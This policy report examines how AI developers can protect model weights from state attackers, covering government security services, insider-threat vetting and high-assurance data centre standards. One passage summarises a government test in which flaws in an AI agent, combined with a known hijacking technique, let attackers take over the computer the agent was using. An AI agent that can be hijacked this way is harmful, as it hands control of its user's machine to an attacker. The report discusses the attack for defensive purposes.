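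On 8 December, the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement named no companies, services or results. Satter (2026), in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, wrote that the statement appeared to respond to reports that the agency was considering restrictions on cryptography research, so the NSA had a reason to present its relations with developers as helpful.

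The statement is still some evidence that collaboration exists, since the companies could have contradicted a false claim. It is much weaker evidence that section 4(c) has changed anything. The NSA's AI centre was already working with industry before the memorandum, and "collaborating" could describe anything from monthly phone calls to a test attack on the systems that store model weights. No developer appears to have publicly described the help it has received under the section. That is partly to be expected, because announcing a new defence would also alert attackers to it.

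A company seeking a partnership can find the centre under its new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also runs the services for military suppliers.

The centre's stated purpose has changed less than its name. When the NSA announced it in 2023, its purpose was to promote the secure adoption of AI "across the national security enterprise and the defense industrial base", according to U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* still says the centre promotes secure AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base, and also states a broader goal of defending the nation's AI through work with industry. The example company fits that broader goal as a possible partner, but it is not one of the clients the NSA set up the centre to serve.

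### The NSA's services for military suppliers

The NSA offers four free services. One is a filter for the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. A company sends its lookups through the filter, which blocks connections to domains known to be malicious.

In the invented theft of 8 December, the filter would have blocked the connection if the thief's software had looked up a domain that the NSA already knew about, and no weights would have left. It would have done nothing if the thief had written the numerical address into the software, because there would have been no lookup. A competent intelligence service can also register a new domain for each target, so the filter works best against attackers who reuse their equipment.

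Attack surface management shows a company what an attacker can see from the internet, such as a forgotten test server or a login page that doesn't require a second proof of identity. It is useful for a developer whose engineers set up new machines every week.

The third service, continuous autonomous penetration testing, starts inside the network. Software tries to move from one machine to another, as an intruder would, and the company receives advice on what to fix. At the example company, the testing might reveal that a password stored on a researcher's laptop also opens a weight server, but it would not reveal that a technician had accepted a bribe. Because the tool can reach much of the network, the company has to protect it as carefully as an administrator's account.

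Frequent testing shortens the time that a flaw stays open. If a flaw appears at a random moment and a company tests at intervals of length *T*, an average of *T*/2 passes before a test can find it. That is six months for yearly tests and three and a half days for weekly ones. The calculation applies only to flaws that the testing software can detect, and it excludes the time needed to repair them.

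The fourth service, threat intelligence for suppliers, can make the other three more useful. For example, a newly discovered domain can be added to the filter before it appears in any public advisory.

When it advertises the services, the NSA does not state how many companies use them. Officials' remarks in recent years suggest that roughly 1,000 companies have enrolled. The government usually estimates that the defence industrial base includes more than 100,000 companies. If both figures are about right, around 1 per cent of the companies that might qualify use the services. Many of the rest may not know about them, or may not want an intelligence agency involved with their networks. The number of users that train frontier models is not public.

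### Who qualifies

Any company with a defence department contract or access to the department's non-public information can enrol. Eligibility does not depend on how valuable a company's models would be to a thief.

A large developer that sells its models to the Pentagon qualifies for this help. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), the Pentagon said around the end of April 2026 that it had agreements with seven AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over how the military could use its models. A dispute with the Pentagon does not give foreign spies any less reason to steal from a developer.

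A developer can also lose its eligibility. NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One such policy is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing and testing. A developer whose contract is at risk should ask early whether its security services would end with it.

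The example company has no contract, so it probably doesn't qualify. It might qualify if it handled non-public defence information for a customer, but it would then have to follow strict rules about where to store that information and who could see it. Bidding for a small contract just to get the services would bring similar obligations, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting intrusions. A partnership under section 4(c) would suit the company better, if the NSA offers one.

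The third developer is a start-up with 20 staff and a specialised model that costs little to copy. Without defence work it doesn't qualify either, and the NSA is unlikely to count its model among the country's most advanced. If it wins a $150,000 military research contract, it can enrol and will be entitled to free help that the example company, with far more valuable weights, could not demand. The NSA adopted the rule to protect military information, and it makes sense for that purpose, but it is a poor way to decide which AI models need protection.

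### What CISA offers

CISA offers its free services to all levels of government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Information technology is an official critical infrastructure sector, so both the example company and the start-up have a reasonable case for enrolling, even if they do no defence work.

Vulnerability scanning is the easiest service to get. A company gives CISA a list of its public internet addresses, and the agency checks them for known flaws and sends a weekly report. CISA said about 7,800 infrastructure organisations were enrolled in August 2024. The scans overlap with the NSA's attack surface service and would catch an exposed server with an old flaw. They can't check the internal network where the weights are stored, and a company with a capable security team should already be running similar scans.

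CISA also supplies scripts for emergency drills. The example company could use one to rehearse the night of 8 December, with one person playing the landlord and another playing the lawyer who wants to withhold the list of hostile addresses. Using a script takes little of CISA's time, which matters because the agency has lost staff.

Security agencies run full red-team attacks on a few organisations. In July 2024, CISA reported that its team had broken into a federal agency through an unpatched server and gone unnoticed for about five months. That November, it reported that another team had broken into an infrastructure operator through a hidden access tool that earlier testers had left behind. Managers there had also decided not to prioritise fixing a weakness that their own staff had found.

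An intruder can copy a model's weights in far less than five months. If the example company needed 150 days to notice an intruder, a rule that copying must take ten times as long would cap the transfer speed for a 1-terabyte file at about 62 kilobits a second, close to that of an old dial-up modem. No company could serve customers at that speed. The example company would have to notice intruders much faster, and an exercise like CISA's would show where to start.

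CISA may not be able to run many more of these exercises. In March 2025 it ended contracts that had supplied some of its testers, though it denied laying off its red team. The example company can ask for an exercise but should not base its security plan on getting one.

### The CAISI agreements

The best-known help that leading developers receive is model testing by CAISI. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Insurance Journal reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do.

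The figure of 40 doesn't show how often CAISI tested each developer's models. CAISI also evaluates foreign models, including one from DeepSeek, according to Horizon, and the total may include those. Outsiders now have less information about its work. The centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

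The agreements provide for evaluations before release and for research on capabilities and AI security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A typical evaluation tests whether a model could help someone attack a bank or make a dangerous chemical. In October 2026 the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the renamed centre, to help agencies judge that sort of risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A model's score on such a test does not depend on how well its weights are protected.

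The average harm to others from theft in a year is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that someone steals the weights that year and *H* is the harm they could then do. If the example company puts *p* at 10 per cent and *H* at $2 billion, the average harm is $200 million. Suppose CAISI finds that the model is better at attacking hospitals than anyone thought, and the company raises *H* to $6 billion. The average harm triples to $600 million, which is a good reason to spend more on security. But *p* is still the company's original guess, because nobody has tested it by trying to steal the weights.

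Testing can even slightly increase *p*, because an account that gives access to a model with reduced safeguards is valuable to a thief. If testers ran the model on their own machines, there would also be another copy of the weights to guard. The developer should therefore ask how the centre protects its accounts, and close those accounts when the test ends.

Some of CAISI's work comes closer to ordinary security. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known way of hijacking such agents, the flaws let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This help made customers safer, but the testers were examining a product that anyone could buy and did not try to reach OpenAI's internal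 network or its model weights.

The NSA also has a growing part in model testing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but had not named the companies in the government's new voluntary programme. A developer could have frequent contact with the NSA through that programme without the agency ever checking the developer's own security.

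### How a government test attack could work

Suppose the NSA agreed to send eight people to attack the example company for six weeks. As a target, the company could create a 1-terabyte file of random numbers and store it next to the real weights, with the same protection. The team would win if it copied that file to a server it controlled. The test would then be realistic without giving the government a copy of the model.

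The two sides would next agree on the scope in writing. It might include staff laptops, chat channels, model weight storage and the doors of the data centre, and exclude customers' data and employees' homes. The data centre's landlord would also have to sign before the team could test the landlord's technicians and locks. NSPM-11 gives the agencies no new legal powers, so NSA lawyers would have to confirm that the agency may work on a private American network.

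The rules would forbid bribes, threats and damage, and provide a way to stop the exercise at once. Perhaps three people at the company would know about it, because a security team that expects an attack will watch more closely than usual. Those three would need a quick way to tell the testers from a real intruder. Otherwise a night engineer might find a real theft, and a manager who knew about the exercise might tell the engineer to ignore it. The testers could record every address they use in a sealed file that the three could open in an emergency.

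Protecting the company's secrets would be harder. The testers would learn how its network is built and where it is weak, and they might come across unpublished training methods. The NSA also has other interests in AI companies, because it tests their models and is part of a military that buys those models. The agreement should therefore list who may read the findings, forbid using them for anything except improving the company's security, and set a date for deleting the raw data.

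The NSA would probably not use its best tools in the test, because doing so could expose them. If its team used an unpublished software flaw, the company's logs might record it, and an intruder already reading those logs could learn it too. The test would therefore understate what a leading foreign service could do. To address this, the team could tell the three contacts that it can take over a certain kind of server, and the company could give it control of one. The exercise would then show what happens after such a break-in without revealing how to carry it out.

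After six weeks, the company would need an unclassified report that lists each step the team took, when it happened, and whether anyone noticed. The most valuable entry might be a correct alarm that someone dismissed because they thought the activity was a backup.

The company would then make repairs, and the team would return after perhaps three months. The team should retry the old route and also look for a new one, since a company can easily block one route while leaving a similar one open.

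If the team failed to steal the file, that would be only limited evidence that the company is secure. If each attack independently has the same chance *s* of success, the chance that three in a row fail is (1 − *s*)³, which is still 5 per cent when *s* is about 63 per cent. Three failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent standard, that an attack of this kind would succeed more than half the time. The team would also be small, with eight people working for six weeks, or 48 person-weeks. RAND's definition of the attackers that SL4 should stop allows 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. An exercise of this size is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't establish that a company is safe from a state.

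No government exercise of this kind against a frontier developer appears to be publicly documented. CISA's published exercises were against other kinds of organisations, and CAISI's known tests were of models and products. An exercise may have taken place in secret, since neither side would have much reason to announce a test that the company failed. But a company that passed might well want to advertise it, and none is known to have done so.

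### Services, eligibility and evidence of use

| Service | Provider | Who can get it | What it protects | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership under section 4(c) | NSA, with the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence | Willing companies with cutting-edge AI, as the agencies see fit | Potentially models, research, staff and data centres | The NSA said in December 2026 that it was collaborating with AI labs, without naming any company, service or result |
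| DNS filter and attack surface management | NSA | Companies with a defence contract or non-public defence information | Computers that connect to the internet | Roughly a thousand companies across all NSA supplier services; number of AI developers unknown |
| Autonomous penetration testing | NSA | Same as above | Internal network, possibly including weight servers | Included in the same rough total |
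| Threat intelligence for suppliers | NSA | Same as above | Whatever the known attackers are targeting | Included in the same rough total |
| Vulnerability scanning | CISA | Governments and critical infrastructure, probably including AI developers as technology companies | Servers visible from the internet | About 7,800 infrastructure organisations in August 2024 |
| Red-team attack | CISA | Same as above, but only for a few | The whole network | Published reports on a federal agency and an infrastructure operator; none on an AI developer |
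| Model evaluation | CAISI, now CAISSI | Developers with a voluntary agreement; five by May 2026 | The public, from misuse of a model; sometimes users of a product | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Test theft of model weights | None known | Possible under section 4(c) | Model weights | None |

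## Vetting staff and guarding against insiders

The rules for a government test attack would forbid bribes, so the test could not show whether any of the 40 people who can read the example company's weights would take money from a foreign intelligence service. The company can do part of the work of checking people before they get access and watching for changes afterwards on its own, but the government holds some of the most useful records.

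### What a clearance investigation adds

A commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment, as Gekker and colleagues note. A US clearance investigation covers far more. Under 1998 federal guidelines in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, officials examine "a sufficient period of a person's life" before trusting someone with classified information.

| Subject | Typical commercial check | Clearance investigation | Can a company do the same? |
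|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Court records | Court records, fingerprints and police files | Partly |
| Past jobs | Dates and job titles | The same, plus interviews | Yes, at a cost |
| Money | Often nothing | Debts and unexplained income | Partly, with the person's consent |
| Foreign ties | Nothing | Contacts and travel, compared with intelligence files | It can ask, but cannot see the files |
| Health and drugs | Sometimes a drug test | Drug use and patterns of mental health treatment | Only within narrow legal limits |
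| Lie detector | None | For some posts | Rarely |

Employment law limits how private developers can vet applicants. Federal law bars most private employers from screening them with lie detectors, and disability law bars questions about mental health before a job offer. Private employers also have weaker penalties for lying than the government does. They can usually only dismiss the person, while a false answer on an official form can lead to prosecution.

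The intelligence files probably matter most. An applicant's former flatmate might work for a foreign spy agency. The example company can ask about friends abroad, but it will learn only what the applicant knows and chooses to say. A US agency may already know who employs the flatmate.

### Thefts by trusted employees

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models.

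In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft "a calculated breach of trust". In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge wrote that the trial gave no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

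The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September he received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and an order to repay nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are a government decision and do not reinstate the espionage finding.

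Gekker and colleagues cite the case as an example of states seeking American AI technology through insiders. After the August ruling, the case is much better evidence that an employee with commercial ambitions can take a great deal. It also shows the limits of a check at hiring, because if prosecutors had the dates right, even a full clearance investigation in May 2019 could not have found thefts that began in 2022. Google needed to notice a change in someone it already trusted, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the company eventually detected and reported the copying.

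A smaller case also ended in 2026. Guy Galanti, a senior manager at the Arizona chip-equipment firm Green Technology Investments, pleaded guilty in May to conspiring to steal a design for finding microscopic defects in glass wafers. Over several months he had secretly sent photos, information and software to someone who ran a competing Taiwanese company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In June a judge sentenced him to the nine months he had already spent in custody and three years of supervised release. A cap on data leaving the servers might not have helped, because a few photographs contain little data.

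Other cases remain unproven. In August, The Next Web reported that Taiwanese prosecutors had detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and that the United States had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Both cases involve moving hardware, so they are weak evidence about model theft even if the accusations are true.

### Applicants with false identities

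North Korean operatives apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or invented identities. Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 suspected attempts by December 2026, about twice its total a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). ITPro reported that the earlier total was about 1,800 over 18 months and that at least one applicant had got through. If both figures are running totals, the rate rose from about 100 flagged attempts a month to about 175. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and Amazon's suspicion does not prove that an applicant was a North Korean operative.

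The start-up Endorsed has made a much larger claim, that half of applications for remote IT jobs show signs of North Korean fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). This is the vendor's own count, and honest applicants can show some of the same signs. For instance, according to CyberInsider, Amazon's investigators check whether a US phone number starts with "+1" instead of "1", but treat the "+1" prefix as a weak sign unless others accompany it.

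Applicants working for North Korea usually aim to earn wages for the government's weapons programmes, Amazon's security chief wrote in a post quoted by BBC News (2025). But a hire who wants only a salary still has a company login, which a spy agency could use later. CyberInsider reports that these applicants are moving towards AI and machine learning jobs.

Many North Korean operatives who take remote jobs depend on a "laptop farm", a US house where a helper keeps employers' laptops running. The operative controls a laptop from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet address. US authorities searched 29 suspected farms in June 2025, and a court sentenced an Arizona operator to more than eight years in prison the next month, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says It Blocked 1,800 Suspected North Korean Job Applicants Since 2024*. In June 2026 the security firm Nisos said it had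 infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews and ran its laptops from a US farm (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*).

An ordinary background check offers little protection against an applicant who uses a stolen identity. In July 2024 the security firm KnowBe4 said it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The check was clean because it described the real American whose identity the applicant had stolen. Staff became suspicious when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

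One cheap defence for the example company is to require every new employee to collect a laptop in person, show identity documents and return to the office at irregular intervals. An operative in another country cannot do that, although a hired stand-in might manage it once. The company should apply the rule to everybody, since singling out applicants with Asian names would be unlawful and would miss anyone using a stolen American identity. The rule would not stop a spy who applies under a real name and comes to work every day.

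### Why the company cannot simply ask for clearances

A personnel clearance covers an individual, while a facility clearance covers a company or one of its sites. A company normally needs a facility clearance before its staff can use their personnel clearances on classified contracts. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.

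The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that need. Its guide, *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, ties the need to work on a classified contract. The example company has no such contract, and its weights are private property rather than classified information. Its wish to protect them is sensible but isn't grounds for sponsorship.

Even with a sponsor, the company would have to be organised under US law, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. It must appoint US citizens as its security officer and as the official responsible for insider threats. Both of them and the company's senior manager need clearances. Storing classified material requires a separate approval.

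The wait for a facility clearance is hard to predict. DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67 per cent as incomplete and publishes no processing time, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board for cleared workers. A developer that expects to bid for classified work should look for a sponsor early and prepare the paperwork with someone who has done it before.

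The rule allows two narrow exceptions. An agency that can show a compelling need may request a limited clearance for a single "contract, agreement, or circumstance", and a security partnership with the NSA might count as an agreement. The other exception is for a homeland security programme that shares classified information with critical infrastructure companies. These exceptions might help a few of the example company's managers attend briefings, but they weren't designed for vetting researchers who will never see a classified document.

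### Clearances for sensitive jobs

Gekker and colleagues discuss extending the security clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. These researchers would undergo the most thorough background investigation, and those who were cleared could also receive more detailed warnings. The experts they consulted ranked better government vetting tenth in cost-effectiveness among the field's priorities.

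Nationality is the largest obstacle. An older Defense Department rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for access to classified information*, limits clearances to US citizens, with exceptions for compelling reasons such as special expertise. Suppose 15 of the example company's 40 people are not citizens. If access to the weights required a clearance, the company would need 15 exceptions or have to move those people to other work. Some would probably leave for a competitor, perhaps one abroad.

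The company cannot impose a citizens-only rule on its own. US law forbids employers of its size from discriminating by national origin or rejecting many non-citizens, including refugees and most permanent residents, because of their citizenship status. The law makes exceptions when a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship or a clearance. No such requirement covers the model weights of a developer without government work, so a manager who sent only Chinese-born researchers for extra checks would expose the company to a lawsuit.

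Such proposals respond to a real security concern, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives who live within its reach. But birthplace is a poor predictor of who will betray secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, was born in Wisconsin. He had a top secret clearance and passed two lie detector tests while he was spying.

### Tailored checks without a clearance

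Gekker and colleagues also describe a lighter option that would use only selected parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence. The 40 people would consent, an agency would search its files, and nobody would receive access to classified information. The check could include non-citizens, though an agency may know less about someone who has spent most of their life abroad.

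The United States has done similar screening before. High-risk chemical plants used to send the Department of Homeland Security the names of people with access to sensitive areas, and the department checked them against the government's list of suspected terrorists. The checks stopped in July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. Screening for spies would be harder, because the relevant files contain more rumours and fewer confirmed names.

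Privacy is a serious objection to any deep investigation. A file on someone's debts, affairs and medical treatment is what a foreign intelligence service would want for blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The example company would be wise not to hold such files. An agency could keep the details and tell the company only whether it had found a concern.

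An unexplained warning is also unfair to the employee, who may lose a job without learning why. When the government denies someone a security clearance, it generally gives reasons and allows an appeal. Staff who undergo a tailored check should have similar rights, even if officials must withhold details that would expose a source.

### Access tiers within the company

A company can set up internal access tiers without waiting for the government. The example company might let 10 people read the weights directly and have the other 30 work through an interface that does not allow copying. It would choose the 10 based on what their jobs require and review the list whenever someone changes projects. It could also require two of them to approve any transfer of the weights.

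A comparison with vetting needs invented figures. As before, suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of working for a foreign service in a given year. Suppose also that a tailored check catches half of those who do and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. The company replaces anyone it flags with someone who has passed.

| Chance that the group contains | 40 people | 40 people, vetted | 10 people | 10 people, vetted |
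|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person working for a foreign service | 33% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| At least two | 6% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

On these figures, cutting access from 40 people to 10 helps more than vetting all 40, and it puts nobody under suspicion. Vetting the 40 would flag about four honest people, or roughly 20 for every person it correctly caught, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic dismissal. Vetting would help more than cutting access only if it were far more accurate than these figures assume, and there is little public evidence about how well clearance investigations predict betrayal.

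The bottom row matters if the company requires two people to approve a transfer, but it is probably too optimistic. A recruited employee might recommend a friend from the same intelligence service for the next vacancy, so one recruit would make a second more likely. Two honest people may also stop reading the requests if they approve dozens a day.

Small groups also cause practical problems. Gekker and colleagues warn that strict personnel rules can slow research and create single points of failure. Keeping two approvers on duty at all times means filling 42 eight-hour shifts a week. At five shifts each, that takes 8.4 people, so a group of 10 has little room for holidays or illness. The company could staff fewer shifts by allowing routine transfers only on weekdays and keeping a pair on call for emergencies.

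Tiered vetting protects weights better than algorithmic secrets. Perhaps 300 people at the company know valuable training methods, and they need to discuss them to do their work. A tailored check of all 300 would wrongly flag about 30. To protect these methods, the company has to rely more on keeping projects separate, recording who opens which documents, and asking staff every year about outside jobs and investments. A false answer to that question may be easier to prove than a plan to steal, and it gives the company a reason to investigate.

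### Help available now and help that needs a law

The example company can already buy commercial background checks, verify identities in person and run its own tiers. It can ask its FBI contact to brief staff on how foreign services approach engineers, and it can download the British NPSA's personnel security advice for employers. None of these steps gives the company access to intelligence files.

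Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 lets agencies help willing developers vet staff. The White House did not say whether agencies would give advice on screening or search government records, and no agency appears to have announced either. Because the memorandum gives agencies no new powers, a developer that partners with an agency would still have to follow discrimination and privacy rules.

An agency might be able to run some checks under its current powers if the employee consents in writing, though nobody seems to have tested this publicly for a developer without classified work. A regular service would be legally safer if a statute authorized it. Gekker and colleagues want clear legal authority, criteria for which companies must take part, and protection for the information those companies hand over. Congress would also have to decide whether to allow any limits based on citizenship, how often to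 repeat the checks, and who would hear appeals from wrongly flagged researchers.

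## Building protection against the most capable states

Even if all 40 people who can read the example company's weights were honest, a leading foreign service could tamper with a server before delivery or pick up signals that leak from a chip. SL5, RAND's highest security level, is meant to stop such a service's top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer therefore cannot reach SL5 just by buying more of the security products it already has.

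### What SL5 adds to SL4

| Area | SL4 | Added at SL5 | What a company would need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | More guards, full access logs, no personal devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence | Counterintelligence and defence against an armed attack |
| Hardware | Chips that keep weights encrypted during use, where available | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed | New chip designs from manufacturers |
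| Networks | A hardware limit on outgoing data | No outside connection, except for copies that serve customers | Certified encryption equipment for links between sites |
| Supply chain | Audited devices and a short list of approved software | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier | Trusted factories and checks on foreign suppliers |

The most detailed plan for meeting these requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies, data centre operators and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of that plan, came out in March and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

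In the draft, the whole research network is cut off from the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold every system that has direct access to the weights. Each program must pass testing and receive a digital signature before engineers can run it in an enclave. The engineers work in rooms built to the US standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence, with soundproofed walls, radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

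Each enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer above its data limit must travel on encrypted drives. A van carrying 100 terabytes on a four-hour trip averages about 56 gigabits a second, faster than many network links. But a training run split across two sites may need to exchange results every few seconds, and a van might make one trip a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could make such training infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

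Chips are a harder problem. An SL5 chip would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the server around it or opened the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs generally don't claim to resist physical attack, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Current chips also don't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. A company with 600 staff has little influence over a chipmaker's plans, and new security features take years to develop.

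The draft applies to training and internal use. RAND also does not require complete isolation for copies that serve customers, and says more research is needed before such copies can meet SL5. If the example company trains a model in an enclave and then sells access to it over the internet, a foreign service can attack the commercial copy instead. Full isolation therefore makes most sense for a model that the company keeps to itself, at least for a time. Thiergart and colleagues have this case in mind, and they expect more of frontier models' value to come from AI research inside the company and less from answering customers.

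### What only a government can supply

Gekker and colleagues argue that private firms cannot provide air-gapped sites at secure locations, physical isolation or counterintelligence support on their own. This seems too strong for the first two, since a wealthy company can disconnect a network and hire builders to shield a room. The draft standard lets the company's own chief security officer approve the site, whereas an intelligence agency would normally send its own accreditor. That removes one dependence on government, but the person responsible for the site's security then decides whether it is good enough.

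Other parts are much harder to replace. Private guards can delay armed intruders but could not fight off soldiers, and RAND's list of possible attacks includes a military takeover. A company also can't investigate foreign spies who are recruiting its suppliers' staff. Nevo, who helped write both RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, notes that the US government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. Without it, chipmakers may spend years rediscovering methods that an agency already uses.

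Staff vetting falls in between. The draft sets out five levels of trust for private vetting, the highest of which includes interviews and close monitoring, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private system can be enough against a leading state.

### How long it might take

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies.

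These figures are expert judgements, and the agenda gives no construction schedule or task list from which a reader could derive them. It cites RAND for the definition of the levels, but RAND said only that some of the work might take years. Participants in the workshop behind the agenda ranked priorities, and individual specialists then wrote the detailed sections from the discussion and their own knowledge. The estimates may still be good, since the contributors include people who test and protect frontier developers, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

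The task force has an earlier target. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) described in *Security* a group of about 40 people who wanted US developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the group had a technical track of 100 people and a target of 2028 or 2029. The difference from the agenda is partly one of definition, because the task force wants developers to have the option of SL5, meaning that they could switch it on within six months of deciding to. But a company can't pour concrete and redesign chips in six months, so most of the work would have to be finished by the target date, at least two years before the agenda's earliest date. The two groups also overlap, as Thiergart and colleagues thank three of the agenda's contributors. The dates probably differ because the task force's is a goal and the agenda's is a forecast.

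Faster AI progress makes a five-year estimate less useful for planning. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and their main intended user is a developer approaching that point. On the current path, SL5 will probably arrive too late for that developer, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. AI will also help attackers, so the measures RAND listed in 2024 may no longer be enough by the time a developer has them all in place.

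AI could also shorten the work, but it would speed up some tasks more than others. Suppose two of the five years are spent writing and checking software, and AI makes this five times as fast. If the tasks run one after another, the total falls to 3.4 years. If builders and programmers work at the same time, the total may not fall at all, because the building will take just as long. The estimates therefore remain useful for deciding what to start first. The example company could safely put off some software until 2028, but it should ask now whether its next data centre can have a shielded, separately powered room.

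### Specifications for secure data centres

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It recommended starting with current best practice, then adding security levels that could withstand attacks by states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place.

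The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The call appeared in a passage about military and intelligence sites, so the standards were not originally meant for private training. The first result was a draft that NIST released in July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which private companies can also use voluntarily. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the draft as implementing the plan's call.

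The draft is a long way from a specification for SL5. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, identify the main new threats and suggest basic solutions. They cover access, management, computation and storage within the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to related work, although SL5 differs most from ordinary practice in those areas. The example company could use the draft to review its servers, but its landlord would find little guidance in it on walls or guards. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

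The task force's standard is the one aimed directly at private training runs. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue should find it easier to adopt. Later versions are meant to build on the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold secret information. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk on the SL5 standard and another on a RAND standard for SL3. Hosting these talks does not mean NIST has adopted either standard, but it gives NIST staff a chance to compare them with their own draft.

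### Sites for governments and for private developers

The government plans secure computing sites mostly for its own use. In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a roadmap for supplying the "national security enterprise" with enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the roadmap. Private developers might run their models at these sites for government customers, but the section gives them no right to train their own models there.

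A developer could still benefit indirectly. Builders who complete one shielded AI site will know how to build another, and chipmakers are more likely to add a security feature for the Pentagon than for one start-up. These benefits depend on agencies sharing the designs, parts of which are likely to be classified.

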